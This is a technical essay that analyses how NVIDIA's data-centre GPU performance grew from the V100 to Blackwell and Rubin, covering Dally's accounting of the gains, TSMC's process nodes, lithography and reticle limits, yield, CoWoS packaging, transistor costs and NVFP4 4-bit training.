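Most of the V100's gain over the P100 came from its design. Its 16-bit peak is 5.9 times the P100's at the same 300 watts, although its 12-nanometre process fits only about 3% more transistors into each square millimetre. Each streaming multiprocessor (SM) does four times as much 16-bit arithmetic per cycle, and the chip has 43% more SMs, mainly because the die is a third larger. According to AIwire's *Nvidia’s Mammoth Volta GPU Aims High for AI, HPC* (2017), Jensen Huang said that the V100 had taken several thousand engineers several years and about $3 billion to develop. He gave this round figure at a product launch, and it slightly exceeds NVIDIA's entire R&D spending in fiscal 2016 and 2017 combined, so it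 probably includes work shared with other products.

The A100 got its 2.5-fold gain from 35% more SMs, each doing twice as much per cycle, at a slightly lower clock rate. It has 2.6 times as many transistors as the V100, so throughput per transistor didn't improve. Some of the new transistors went into features that dense FP16 throughput doesn't measure, including support for sparsity, extra number formats and an on-chip cache nearly seven times as large. The A100 also ships with 20 of the design's 128 SMs switched off, compared with 4 of 84 on the V100.

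With the H100, NVIDIA doubled throughput per transistor, but power rose by 75%. Some of the added power goes to a faster clock and to running more of the chip. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a cloud provider's guide, lists the plug-in PCIe version at 350 watts, with a dense FP16 peak of 756 TFLOP/s, or 2.2 TFLOP/s per watt. The SXM version has 31% more peak throughput but uses twice the power. The true difference in efficiency may be smaller, because a card limited to 350 watts may not sustain its top clock rate under a heavy load.

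Memory bandwidth grew more slowly than computing throughput, rising from 900 gigabytes a second on the V100 to 3,350 on the H100, a factor of 3.7. To reach peak throughput, the H100 needed to perform 295 FP16 operations per byte read, compared with 139 for the V100.

At launch, NVIDIA predicted that the H100 would train large language models up to nine times as fast as the A100. Dally reported that preview H100s were up to 6.7 times as fast in MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, as the first A100 entries from two and a half years earlier. But better software had already made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast as in those entries. If the 6.7 and 2.5 figures come from the same test, the new hardware contributed a factor of about 2.7, somewhat less than the 3.2-fold rise in peak FP16 throughput.

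### Huang's law and Dally's accounting

NVIDIA calls its rate of improvement Huang's law, after its chief executive. The magazine IEEE Spectrum coined the name and a Wall Street Journal column made it popular, according to Merritt (2023), in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, an article on NVIDIA's own blog. In Dally's version, the speed at which one GPU runs finished AI models doubles every year. His 2022 talk showed a 317-fold rise in eight years, from the K20X at 3.94 trillion operations a second to the A100 at 1,248. By August 2023 he had added the H100 at 4,000, which made the gain about 1,000-fold in ten years, and he divided it into four factors:

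16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

The complex instructions are mainly matrix instructions that run on tensor cores. "Process" means the move from 28-nanometre manufacturing to TSMC's 5-nanometre family, which includes 4N.

Because the factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the gain among them. A thousandfold gain is almost exactly ten doublings, so each factor's share is its number of doublings divided by ten. Number formats account for four doublings, complex instructions for about 3.6, process for 1.3 and sparsity for one.

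Dally's *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (November 2024) updates the account for the B200, NVIDIA's next accelerator, which has two large dies and a peak of 20,000 trillion operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic.

| Source of gain | 2023 account (H100) | Logarithmic share | 2024 account (B200) | Logarithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
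| Process | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Die size | – | – | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | 100% | 4,800× | 100% |

Dally rounds the newer total to 5,000-fold. He was still citing that figure in a talk posted in June 2026, according to a machine-written summary of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). He puts the gain in energy efficiency over the same 12 years at only 1,250-fold, which implies that the B200 uses about four times as much power as the K20X.

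### Which operations the thousandfold figure counts

Dally's chart labels its scale as 8-bit integer operations, but the K20X figure is for 32-bit arithmetic and the H100 figure is for sparse 8-bit arithmetic. The gain over the K20X depends heavily on which H100 figure is used.

| H100 figure | TFLOP/s | Multiple of the K20X's FP32 peak |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 67 | 17 |
| TF32, dense | 495 | 126 |
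| FP16, dense | 989 | 251 |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 502 |
| FP8, sparse | 3,958 | 1,005 |

Throughput rose at most 17-fold for a simulation that needs full 32-bit precision. It rose up to 251-fold for a developer who moved from 32-bit training on the K20X to 16-bit training on the H100. Only someone running a pruned model in 8-bit arithmetic could get the full thousandfold gain.

Dally discloses most of this. He presents the chart as inference performance, where 8-bit numbers and pruned weights are easiest to use, and lists number formats and sparsity as separate factors. At the 2023 talk he told engineers that "the biggest gain we got was from better number representation", according to an IEEE Spectrum report that StatNano (2023) reposted.

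Del Sozzo and colleagues object to counting the switch to shorter number formats as progress. They argue that Huang's law mixes levels of precision, leaves out the limitations of shorter formats and nearly doubles the estimated rate of progress. They also find it implausible that formats can keep shrinking. Their main comparison excludes sparsity, and Epoch AI also uses dense figures for its hardware trends.

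The objection to mixed formats is less clear-cut. If a model works as well in 16 bits as in 32, its developer does get more training from each chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues accept one such switch in their own FP16 series, which uses FP32 figures for GPUs made before the P100. Their argument about the future is stronger, because going from 32 bits to 8 took two halvings and only three more would leave a single bit.

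It is also unclear how much of the gain came from number formats. The H100's inputs have a quarter as many bits as the K20X's, which by the usual rule for peak throughput accounts for a factor of 4. Dally credits formats with a factor of 16, the square of 4. Squaring would fit the way multipliers shrink as their inputs get narrower, although his slides don't explain the number. The Next Platform, reporting on the same material, credits formats with only a factor of 4 and architecture with 100, which must include sparsity. This lowers the share due to formats from 40% to 20%. Dally's two accounts also seem to use different rules. His format factor doubles from 16 to 32 when inputs go from 8 bits to 4, whereas squaring would have quadrupled it.

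### How much of the gain depended on the process

The factor of 2.5 for process is the most contested part of the account. An article on the blog news technologie 25 (2020), written about the 317-fold version, argues that Huang's law depends on Moore's law and on what remains of Dennard scaling. It points out that most of NVIDIA's large gains came with a new process. The two exceptions it gives are the changes from Kepler to Maxwell (the K20X to the M40) and from Volta to Turing.

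The exceptions don't fit the critique perfectly. Turing, NVIDIA's 2018 architecture, raised Dally's series from 125 to 261, but the new figure is for 8-bit integers. In 16-bit arithmetic the Turing card reaches 130, a gain of 4%. The V100 is a better exception because its transistor density hardly changed, even though its manufacturing process was nominally new.

NVIDIA's published peak throughputs allow a more direct test of Dally's factors. The H100's ordinary FP32 cores use no short formats, matrix instructions or sparsity. If those three factors explained all of the gain except the part from the manufacturing process, FP32 throughput should have risen only 2.5-fold from the K20X to the H100, but it rose 17-fold. On the H100 itself, the sparse FP8 peak is 59 times the ordinary FP32 peak, whereas Dally's factors for formats, instructions and sparsity multiply to 400. The thousandfold gain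 can therefore also be split into 17 × 59. On a logarithmic scale, about 41% of it came from more and faster ordinary cores and 59% from short formats, matrix instructions and sparsity.

Only part of the factor of 17 comes from the manufacturing process. The H100's die is about 1.5 times as large as the K20X's, and the chip uses 700 watts, 2.3 times what Dally gives for Kepler. The 2023 account has no separate factor for die size or power. NVIDIA's designers also contributed by raising the clock rate by half between the K20X and the M40 without a new process.

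One defence of Dally's figure of 2.5 for the past decade is that power limits a modern chip more than space does. In that case, a new process raises throughput only as far as it cuts the energy of each operation, however many transistors it adds. Dally treats the process this way in his 2022 talk. He says Dennard scaling is dead but capacitance still falls, and he expects a factor of 2 to 2.5 from processes beyond 16 nanometres. If his 2.5 for the past decade is also an energy figure, it may be about right as a measure of energy, but it would still understate how much the other gains needed denser silicon.

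Tensor cores and their supporting circuits take up transistors, and the H100 has 11 times as many transistors as the K20X. At the K20X's density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cover about 6,200 square millimetres, more than seven times the reticle limit. Without tensor cores, the H100's 16-bit peak would fall about eightfold, to the 120 TFLOP/s that NVIDIA estimated for its ordinary cores at launch. The new circuits and the denser process each made the other more useful, so no single percentage can exactly measure the process's share of the gain, and Dally's 13% is best read as a low estimate.

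## 2016 to 2026: what TSMC's manufacturing contributes

### What a new node gives a designer

Besides denser circuits, a new process node offers a designer higher speed or lower power. The designer has to trade one against the other, so foundries quote them separately. TSMC expects most customers of its 2-nanometre process to adopt a version called N2P. It claims that N2P is 18% faster than N3E, a 3-nanometre process, at the same power, or uses 36% less power at the same speed. A circuit that ran at 2 gigahertz on 100 watts could run at 2.36 gigahertz on 100 watts, or at 2 gigahertz on 64 watts. The power saving is larger than the speed gain because a circuit that doesn't need the extra speed can run at a lower voltage, and power falls with the square of the voltage.

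The table gives TSMC's claims for each step since the 16-nanometre process used for NVIDIA's P100. The V100's 12-nanometre process was a refinement of that one. Most of the figures come from TSMC's technology pages, including its description of N3E. Those for N5 come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech*, and those for A14 come from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). From Hopper onwards, the last column follows the market research firm TrendForce. Feynman is the generation NVIDIA plans for 2028.

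| Step | Speed at same power | Power at same speed | Density | NVIDIA generation on the newer process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm to N7 | up to +30% | up to −55% | 3× (logic) | Ampere (A100) |
| N7 to N5 | up to +15% | −30% | 1.8× (logic) | Hopper and Blackwell, on 4-nm versions of N5 |
| N5 to N3E | about +20% | over −30% | about 1.6× (logic) | Rubin, on a 3-nm process |
| N3E to N2P | +18% | −36% | 1.2× (logic), 1.15× (whole chip) | – |
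| N2P to A16 | +8–10% | −15–20% | up to 1.1× (whole chip) | Feynman, according to unconfirmed reports |
| N2 to A14 | +10–15% | −25–30% | close to 1.2× (whole chip) | – |

The gain in logic density has shrunk at every step, from 3× to 1.2×. Speed and power have held up better.

These figures come from the seller and have varied. According to Angstronomics' *the truth of tsmc 5nm*, TSMC has claimed that N5's logic density is anywhere from 1.7 to 1.84 times that of N7. Outsiders multiplied such ratios by known N7 densities to get about 171 million transistors per square millimetre, which Angstronomics considers wrong. NVIDIA's chips are a better guide to the density a GPU designer gets. The P100 has 25 million transistors per square millimetre, the A100 66 million and the H100 98 million. NVIDIA's density therefore rose by a factor of 2.6 with the move to N7 and 1.5 with the move to the N5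 family, rather than 3 and 1.8.

### Why on-chip memory lags behind logic

Part of the shortfall comes from SRAM, the memory GPUs use to keep data close to their arithmetic circuits. An SRAM cell usually stores one bit in six transistors. Engineers have shrunk logic at recent nodes partly by redesigning its building blocks, for example by using fewer fins (the raised strips of silicon that carry current) in each transistor, but SRAM cells already use close to the minimum number of fins. The transistors in a cell must also match each other closely, or the cell can lose its bit when the chip reads it, and matching gets harder as transistors get smaller.

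The gap between logic and SRAM scaling used to be modest. According to early TSMC figures reported by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, going from 16 nanometres to N7 raised logic density 3.3-fold and cut an SRAM cell to 0.37 of its former size, a 2.7-fold density gain. Cadence also reported TSMC's density targets for the step from N5 to the first version of N3, which were gains of 1.7× for logic, 1.2× for SRAM and only 1.1× for analog circuits.

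The effect on a whole chip depends on its mix of circuits. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* describes a typical phone chip as 60% logic, 30% SRAM and 10% analog and input-output circuits. On the N3 targets, its new area would be

0.6/1.7 + 0.3/1.2 + 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.69

of the old, so the chip shrinks by 31%, although its logic alone shrinks by 41%. SRAM then takes up 36% of the chip instead of 30%. A second step with identical gains would shrink the chip by only 28%. For a GPU designer, this makes large caches more expensive relative to arithmetic units and increases the chip's dependence on HBM.

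### Why power limits how many transistors can switch

Voltage has barely fallen since the mid-2000s, so transistors have usually shrunk faster than their power use has fallen. By TSMC's figures, N7 fits three times as much logic into a given area, but each circuit still uses 45% of its former power at the same speed, so a die full of busy logic gives off 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 times as much heat per square millimetre. The same calculation gives 1.26 for N5 and 1.12 for N3E. It gives 0.77 for N2P because density rises so little.

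NVIDIA's chips have followed the trend up to N5, going from 0.49 watts per square millimetre of die in the P100 to 0.86 in the H100, counting the power that goes to memory. When a chip reaches the limit of its power supply or cooling, it has to lower its clock rate or leave some circuits idle, which engineers call dark silicon. This limit makes specialised circuits such as tensor cores attractive, since they take up area but draw little power until a program needs them.

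For a chip limited by power, TSMC's figures imply that the move from 16 nanometres to N5 raised throughput by a factor of 1 / (0.45 × 0.70), or about 3.2. The H100 delivers 20 times as many 16-bit FLOP per watt as the P100, which leaves a factor of about six for design. TSMC's figures also suggest that Dally's process factor of 2.5 is low, since it is smaller than 3.2 even though it covers a longer span, starting at 28 nanometres.

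TSMC's latest changes are meant largely to reduce power use. In the N2 family, it has replaced fins with nanosheets, thin layers of silicon that the transistor's gate surrounds on all sides. The gate can then shut off current more completely, which reduces leakage and lets designers use a lower voltage.

A16 keeps the nanosheets and moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, a design TSMC calls Super Power Rail. A chip that uses 700 watts at 0.7 volts draws 1,000 amperes, so even 0.05 milliohms of resistance in the wiring would lower the voltage by 0.05 volts, or 7% of the supply. Wiring on the back can be thicker and shorter, and it leaves more room for signals on the front. TSMC disclosed no transistor dimensions when it presented A16 at a 2026 conference, and 大原 (2026), in *TSMCのA16プロセスの詳細が判明！*, suggests that most of the gain comes from the power wiring.

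### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography and the reticle limit

A lithography machine projects the pattern on each mask plate onto the wafer at a quarter of its size. The smallest feature it can print is roughly

feature size = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

where numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process and can't fall below 0.25. With k at 0.3, the best 193-nanometre machines, with an aperture of 1.35, print features of about 43 nanometres. EUV machines, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, reach about 12.

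EUV light is hard to work with. The machine makes it by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and directs it with mirrors in a vacuum because glass and air absorb it. Without EUV, a chipmaker can divide one dense layer among several masks and expose the wafer once for each, but every extra mask adds cost, time and another chance of misalignment. TSMC made the A100 this way, on its original N7 process. N7+ was its first process to use EUV in volume production, and it uses EUV extensively in N5, the process family used for the H100.

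The reticle limit is 26 × 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. Lithography shrinks the mask pattern fourfold, so a die of that size needs a pattern of 104 × 132 millimetres, which nearly fills a standard six-inch plate. NVIDIA has designed its largest dies close to the limit since the V100.

The next generation of machines, High-NA EUV, will tighten the limit. They raise the aperture to 0.55, which would bring the features in the example down to about 7 nanometres. But their mirrors shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction, so each exposure covers only half the area, about 429 square millimetres. A die the size of the H100's would need two exposures aligned almost perfectly, a technique called stitching. In July 2026, an analyst asked C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, whether stitching could slow adoption of High-NA machines. Wei replied that TSMC takes the half-size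 field into account when it considers manufacturing cost.

TSMC and ASML have since proposed that the industry move to 12-inch masks, which would remove the need for stitching. They want a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. TSMC (2026) announced that it intends to use High-NA machines in volume production from 2030, at first with six-inch masks. Designers who want to use High-NA for large accelerators before 12-inch masks are in production will have to accept stitching or smaller dies.

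### Defects, yield and spare cores

The H100's die, which NVIDIA calls GH100, has an area of 8.14 square centimetres. Under the simple exponential model of yield, 44% of these dies would have no defects if there were 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and 9% would have none if there were 0.3.

NVIDIA can use imperfect dies by switching off damaged multiprocessors. The full GH100 die has 144 streaming multiprocessors with 128 FP32 cores each, or 18,432 cores. The H100 SXM, which uses this die, has 132 multiprocessors enabled, or 16,896 cores.

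Suppose the multiprocessors cover half of the die and any defect elsewhere is fatal. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the multiprocessors on a die have 0.4 defects on average, so a die almost never has more than the 12 damaged multiprocessors NVIDIA can switch off. The usable share of dies is therefore 67%, the chance that the other half has no defects. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the usable share is 30%, more than three times the share of dies with no defects at all. The real shares are probably higher, because memory circuits also have spares. Switching off 12 of the 144 multiprocessors does reduce the die's potential throughput by about 8%. With all 144 running at the same clock rate, the H100's peak would be about 1,079 TFLOP/s instead of 989.

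Defect rates fall as a process matures, and Tom's Hardware reports TSMC's claim that they fell faster on N5 than on N7. Using fewer masks also raises yield. TSMC says that an N7 design remade on N6, which needs fewer masks because it uses more EUV layers, has a higher yield at the same die size.

Large accelerators have to wait for a new process to mature because its early defect rate is too high for large dies. In July 2026 TSMC reported a yield of close to 90% on a 256-megabit SRAM test chip for A14. At TSMC's reported N2 density of roughly 38 megabits per square millimetre, that much memory covers less than 7 square millimetres. A 90% yield on an area that small implies about 1.6 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, about a fifth of 100-square-millimetre phone chips would work, and practically no GH100-sized die would be free of defects. Memory cells are unusually sensitive to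 defects, so this estimate overstates the problem for logic, and TSMC has until 2028 to reduce the defect rate.

### How CoWoS gets past the reticle limit

CoWoS starts with finished dies, which TSMC tests so that it packages only working ones. It then places them beside the HBM stacks on the finely wired base, called an interposer. Thousands of tiny solder bumps connect each die to the interposer. The interposer sits on a larger substrate, which carries power and signals between it and the circuit board.

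The reticle limit applies to a single exposure, but the wiring on an interposer is coarse enough for TSMC to join several exposures side by side. In CoWoS-L, the version Rubin uses, the base is mostly moulded plastic, with small silicon bridges where neighbouring dies need the densest connections.

Joining dies after testing also saves silicon. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a hypothetical single die of 1,600 square millimetres would be free of defects 20% of the time. A die half that size would be free of defects 45% of the time, and TSMC can pair the good ones, so more than twice as much of the silicon ends up in products.

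But a failure during packaging can waste every die and memory stack in the package. If each of ten components has a 99.8% chance of joining correctly, 98% of packages work. With 30 components, the share drops to 94%.

TSMC also measures the size of these packages in reticle limits. Wei said on the company's October 2026 earnings call that it had packages of five reticle sizes in "real-world production" with excellent yield, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers If Intel’s Advanced Packaging*. He said he didn't believe any other company could do this. TSMC is developing packages of nine and 14 reticle sizes, as 张's *台积电法说会* (2026) also reports. Wei's "five" is probably rounded, since TSMC (2026) said in April that the size already in production was 5.5. Wei gave no yield figure, but IT之家's *台积电已量产 5 倍光罩尺寸先进封装且良率优异，随时可为竞争对手客户“救场* (2026) cites an August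 press report of more than 98% for several AI customers.

Intel offers a rival method, EMIB-T. Intel's chief executive said in July that it was meeting its yield targets and that the company was preparing to increase production for customers' 2027 products. Wei's claim that TSMC is alone therefore applies to volume production in 2026 and may not hold for long.

The 14-reticle package, due in 2028, would hold about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. That is about five times as many compute dies as Rubin has, so peak throughput per accelerator could rise about fivefold without better transistors. Silicon area would rise by the same factor, and power by nearly as much.

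Such a package would also fit badly on a round wafer. It would cover about 12,000 square millimetres, so if it were square, only three would fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, using about half its area. TSMC is working on CoPoS, which replaces the wafer with a rectangular panel, to keep future packaging costs down.

### The memory that TSMC does not make

TSMC can make every processor die in an accelerator, but the HBM has to come from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron. The memory chips in HBM are DRAM, which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor and needs a different manufacturing process from processors.

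TSMC's role in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is growing through the base die, the chip at the bottom of each memory stack. The base die contains the circuits that pass data between the memory and the processor. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei listed HBM base dies among the products that use its 3-nanometre processes. A faster base die can help move data in and out of the stack, but the amount of data a stack holds still depends on the memory makers.

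Larger packages increase this dependence. The H100 has five memory stacks, while TSMC plans a 9.5-reticle package with room for up to 12, according to Converge Digest, and a 14-reticle one with room for 20. If memory makers can't supply enough stacks, or fast enough ones, TSMC's progress on the processor dies will raise peak throughput more than useful work.

### TSMC's roadmap

N2 entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025. Its share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 3% in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third.

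| Share of wafer revenue, 2026 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | – | 3% | 8% |
| 3 nm | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| 5 nm | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| 7 nm | 13% | 11% | 10% |

TrendForce notes that NVIDIA usually prefers a mature process to the newest one, and its data-centre GPUs haven't moved to TSMC's N2 process yet. TSMC began volume production of N7 in 2018, N5 in 2020 and N3 in 2022. NVIDIA's first data-centre GPUs on these process families arrived in 2020, 2022 and 2026, so the N3 family was already four years old when Rubin used it.

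A16 could shorten the delay. heise online's *Nvidia to become TSMC's first customer for A16 technology* relays a Taiwanese report that NVIDIA was considering A16 for Feynman. NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this.

TSMC's announced dates are as follows.

| Technology | Date | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A16 | ready for production in 2026 | power wiring on the back of the chip |
| 9.5-reticle CoWoS | 2027 | up to 12 HBM stacks |
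| A14 | trial production in 2027, volume in 2028 | second generation of nanosheets |
| N2U | 2028 | 3–4% more speed or 8–10% less power than N2P |
| 14-reticle CoWoS | 2028 | about 10 compute dies and 20 HBM stacks |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 with 6% less area |
| A12 | 2029 | A14 with power wiring on the back |
| High-NA EUV | from 2030 | finer features, half-size exposures |

The date for A16 is the least clear. 황 (2026), in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*, relays a Taiwanese newspaper's report that volume production would start in the fourth quarter of 2026. On its own page, TSMC promises only that the process will be ready that year. 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, reports that the volume depends on when customers launch their products. Wei expects some AI accelerators to use the new power wiring but sees no need for it in phones, so TSMC can't count on phone orders to fill A16 lines early,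 as those orders did for older nodes.

When TSMC (2025) announced A14, it planned production for 2028, and Wei gave the same date in October 2026. A14 and A13 are both due before TSMC adopts High-NA, so TSMC has to achieve their gains with existing EUV machines. For the longer term, *Dr. Y.J. Mii on TSMC Technology Leadership in 2026* (Nenni, 2026) describes TSMC's research on stacking one of the two types of transistor that logic circuits need on top of the other, which would raise density without finer printing.

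### Does shrinking still make transistors cheaper?

For most of the industry's history, each new node made transistors cheaper as well as smaller. Whether it does so now depends on three numbers:

cost per transistor = wafer cost / (transistors per wafer × yield)

If yield stays the same, a new node lowers the cost per transistor only when transistor density rises by a larger factor than wafer cost. TSMC publishes neither its wafer prices nor its cost per transistor, so outsiders have to estimate them.

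*AI Chips* (2020), a report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is one of the more careful attempts to estimate chip costs. They estimated that a customer paid $9,346 for a 7-nanometre wafer and $16,988 for a 5-nanometre one. A large chip with a fixed number of transistors would cost $331 at 16 nanometres, $233 at 7 and $238 at 5. By this estimate, the cost stopped falling at 5 nanometres because an 82% rise in the wafer price cancelled an 80% gain in transistor density. NVIDIA's density gain from the A100 to the H100 was only 50%, so at those wafer prices its transistors would have become about 20% more expensive. But the estimate dates from the 5-nanometre process's first year, when TSMC had just bought the machines, and prices may have changed since.

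In September 2022, when reporters asked about the prices of NVIDIA's new gaming cards, CEO Jensen Huang said that Moore's law was dead and that falling chip prices were "a story of the past". He was defending a price rise, so his statement is weak evidence about TSMC's costs, but better evidence of what a large customer expected to pay.

TSMC presents new nodes mainly in terms of speed, power and density. When it discusses cost, it is more hopeful than Huang. In an announcement with ASML, it predicts that 12-inch masks will make future leading-edge chips more cost-effective. It also sells cheaper versions of older nodes, such as N4C in the N5 family. But Wei said in July that TSMC was paying inflated prices for its tools.

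TSMC's profit margins give some indirect evidence. In July, TSMC expected N2 to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. Its third-quarter margin was 66.4%. If N2 had that effect and brought in about 8% of revenue, its own gross margin was about 20–30%, compared with about 70% for everything else, and TSMC spent 70 to 80 cents to make each dollar's worth of N2 wafers. Much of that is a start-up cost. N3 was due to reach the company's average margin in the second half of 2026, almost four years after volume production began, and TSMC's finance chief said that margins are generally very high once a node's equipment has fully depreciated.

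Some of the disagreement is therefore about whether to measure TSMC's cost of making a transistor, which falls as a node ages, or the price customers pay, which includes TSMC's profit. Both sides can be right if TSMC doesn't lower its prices as its costs fall.

As density gains shrink, a smaller increase in wafer price is enough to raise the cost per transistor. A typical chip on N2P is 1.15 times as dense as one on N3E, so its transistors cost more if the wafer price is more than 15% higher.

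A higher cost per transistor may not matter much for an accelerator. Suppose an N3E wafer costs $20,000 and yields 40 good large dies, so each die costs $500. If an N2P wafer costs 30% more, the same number of transistors costs about $565. But a die that used 500 watts on N3E would use 180 watts less on N2P at the same speed. Over five years of constant use at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that saves about $630 in electricity, almost ten times the extra cost of the silicon. A phone chip is idle most of the time, so its buyers have much less to gain.

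## 2024 to 2026: Blackwell and Rubin

The H100's die was already almost as large as a lithography machine can expose, so NVIDIA couldn't enlarge it much. Its Blackwell architecture, announced in March 2024, instead added a second die. Blackwell also added tensor cores that multiply 4-bit numbers, half the length of the H100's 8-bit numbers (FP8). The B200 and the later B300 are Blackwell accelerators. Rubin, from 2026, has the same two features and uses a newer manufacturing process.

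### Two dies that act as one GPU

Del Sozzo and colleagues say NVIDIA moved to two dies because its chips were approaching the reticle limit. They also note that smaller dies usually have better yields, but Blackwell gains little from this because each of its dies is about as large as the H100's.

Blackwell's two dies sit side by side in one package, joined by a connection called NV-HBI. It carries 10 terabytes a second, more than the 8 terabytes a second that the accelerator's memory supplies. Each die can therefore use memory attached to the other at close to full speed, and software can treat the pair as one GPU. The two GPUs on the K80 board had only a slow link between them.

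Most of Blackwell's gain in 16-bit arithmetic comes from adding a second die. The B200's dense FP16 peak is about 2.5 times the H100's. Doubling the number of dies accounts for a factor of 2, and the remaining factor of 1.25 comes from everything else, including a refined version of the same TSMC process family.

### How NVFP4 stores numbers

A 4-bit number has only 16 possible codes. In Blackwell's layout, which has a sign bit, two exponent bits and one digit bit, the codes stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. A neural network's weights can't fit that short list without help, so NVFP4 adds scale factors:

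value ≈ 4-bit number × block scale × tensor scale

In NVFP4, each block of 16 neighbouring numbers shares an 8-bit scale in the E4M3 format, and the whole matrix shares a 32-bit scale. The block scales add half a bit per number, so NVFP4 uses about 4.5 bits per number.

Suppose the largest of 16 weights is 0.03. The software sets a combined scale of about 0.005, which turns 0.03 into 6, the largest value the format can hold. A weight of 0.021 becomes 4.2, which rounds to 4 and converts back to 0.020. A weight of 0.001 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero.

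Blackwell also supports MXFP4, an open industry format in which 32 numbers share a scale that must be a power of two. The smallest power of two that keeps 0.03 within range is 1/128, or about 0.0078, which leaves the code for 6 unused. Divided by this scale, the weight of 0.021 becomes 2.7, which rounds to 3 and is decoded as 0.023, with more than twice the error.

The tensor core multiplies the 4-bit numbers, applies the scales to each block's partial sum, and adds up the results in FP32. According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a B200 in the GB200 module, which pairs GPUs with NVIDIA's own CPU, has a peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic four times its peak in BF16. For a B300 in the matching GB300 module, the 4-bit peak is six times the BF16 peak. In 8-bit arithmetic, both chips reach only twice their BF16 peak. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research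 firm, NVIDIA got the B300's extra 4-bit throughput without changing the manufacturing process.

### Keeping 4-bit training stable

NVIDIA's researchers found that training diverged, meaning the model got worse instead of better, when every linear layer used 4-bit numbers. Linear layers multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights. The last few caused the divergence because they need more range and precision. NVIDIA's recipe keeps about 15% of the linear layers in BF16 or an 8-bit format, most of them near the end of the network. The attention calculation and the master copy of the weights also stay in 16 or 32 bits.

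Rounding to the nearest whole number would always turn a gradient of 2.2 into 2, and small errors in the same direction can build up over millions of steps. NVIDIA instead rounds gradients at random, in this case to 2 with a probability of 80% and to 3 with a probability of 20%, so that the average remains 2.2.

An occasional very large number also causes problems, because it forces a large scale on its block and pushes the other values in the block towards zero. A Hadamard transform spreads such a number out by replacing a group of values with sums and differences of them. For example, the four values 8, 0, 0 and 0 become 4, 4, 4 and 4. NVIDIA uses the transform only when computing the gradients of the weights, and applies it to both inputs of the matrix multiplication so that the transforms cancel in the product.

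In the last part of the recipe, NVIDIA gives each 16 × 16 square of weights a single scale, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded values. One pass reads the weight matrix along its rows and the other along its columns. If each scale covered only a line of 16 weights, the two passes would round the same weight differently, and the gradients would be calculated for a slightly different network from the one used in the forward pass.

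To test the recipe, NVIDIA's researchers took a 12-billion-parameter model after 3.43 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training and removed one part of the recipe at a time. Each removal raised the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token.

### How close 4-bit training comes to longer formats

Training of that model continued to 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed within 1% of the loss of an otherwise similar FP8 model for most of the run and finished slightly more than 1.5% higher. NVIDIA then used NVFP4 for its Nemotron 3 family of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters (the "active" parameters) for each token. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) covers two of the models, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest.

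Two papers from October 2026 compare recipes for 4-bit training. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, by Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, combined the best parts of several recipes and reduced the loss gap by 0.24 to 0.36 percentage points compared with NVIDIA's original recipe. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* tested ten recipes on less data.

| Source | Parameters | Training tokens | Baseline | Excess loss |
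|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | just over 1.5% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | about 1.5% |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | 3 billion and 8 billion active | up to 25 trillion | BF16 | under 1% and under 0.6% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | switch to BF16 | under 0.4% on average |
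| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | BF16 | 0.87% to 6.53%, by recipe |

NVIDIA sells the hardware and ran most of these experiments. The Ultra result also has an unusual baseline. NVIDIA took copies of the 4-bit model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each in BF16 for 74 billion more, instead of training a second 550-billion-parameter model entirely in BF16, which would have been very expensive. This method shows how much loss switching to BF16 recovers, but it could miss lasting harm from the earlier 4-bit training.

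Ultra's training also diverged at one point, and switching to BF16 didn't fix it. The number format therefore probably wasn't the cause, unless 4-bit training had already damaged the weights.

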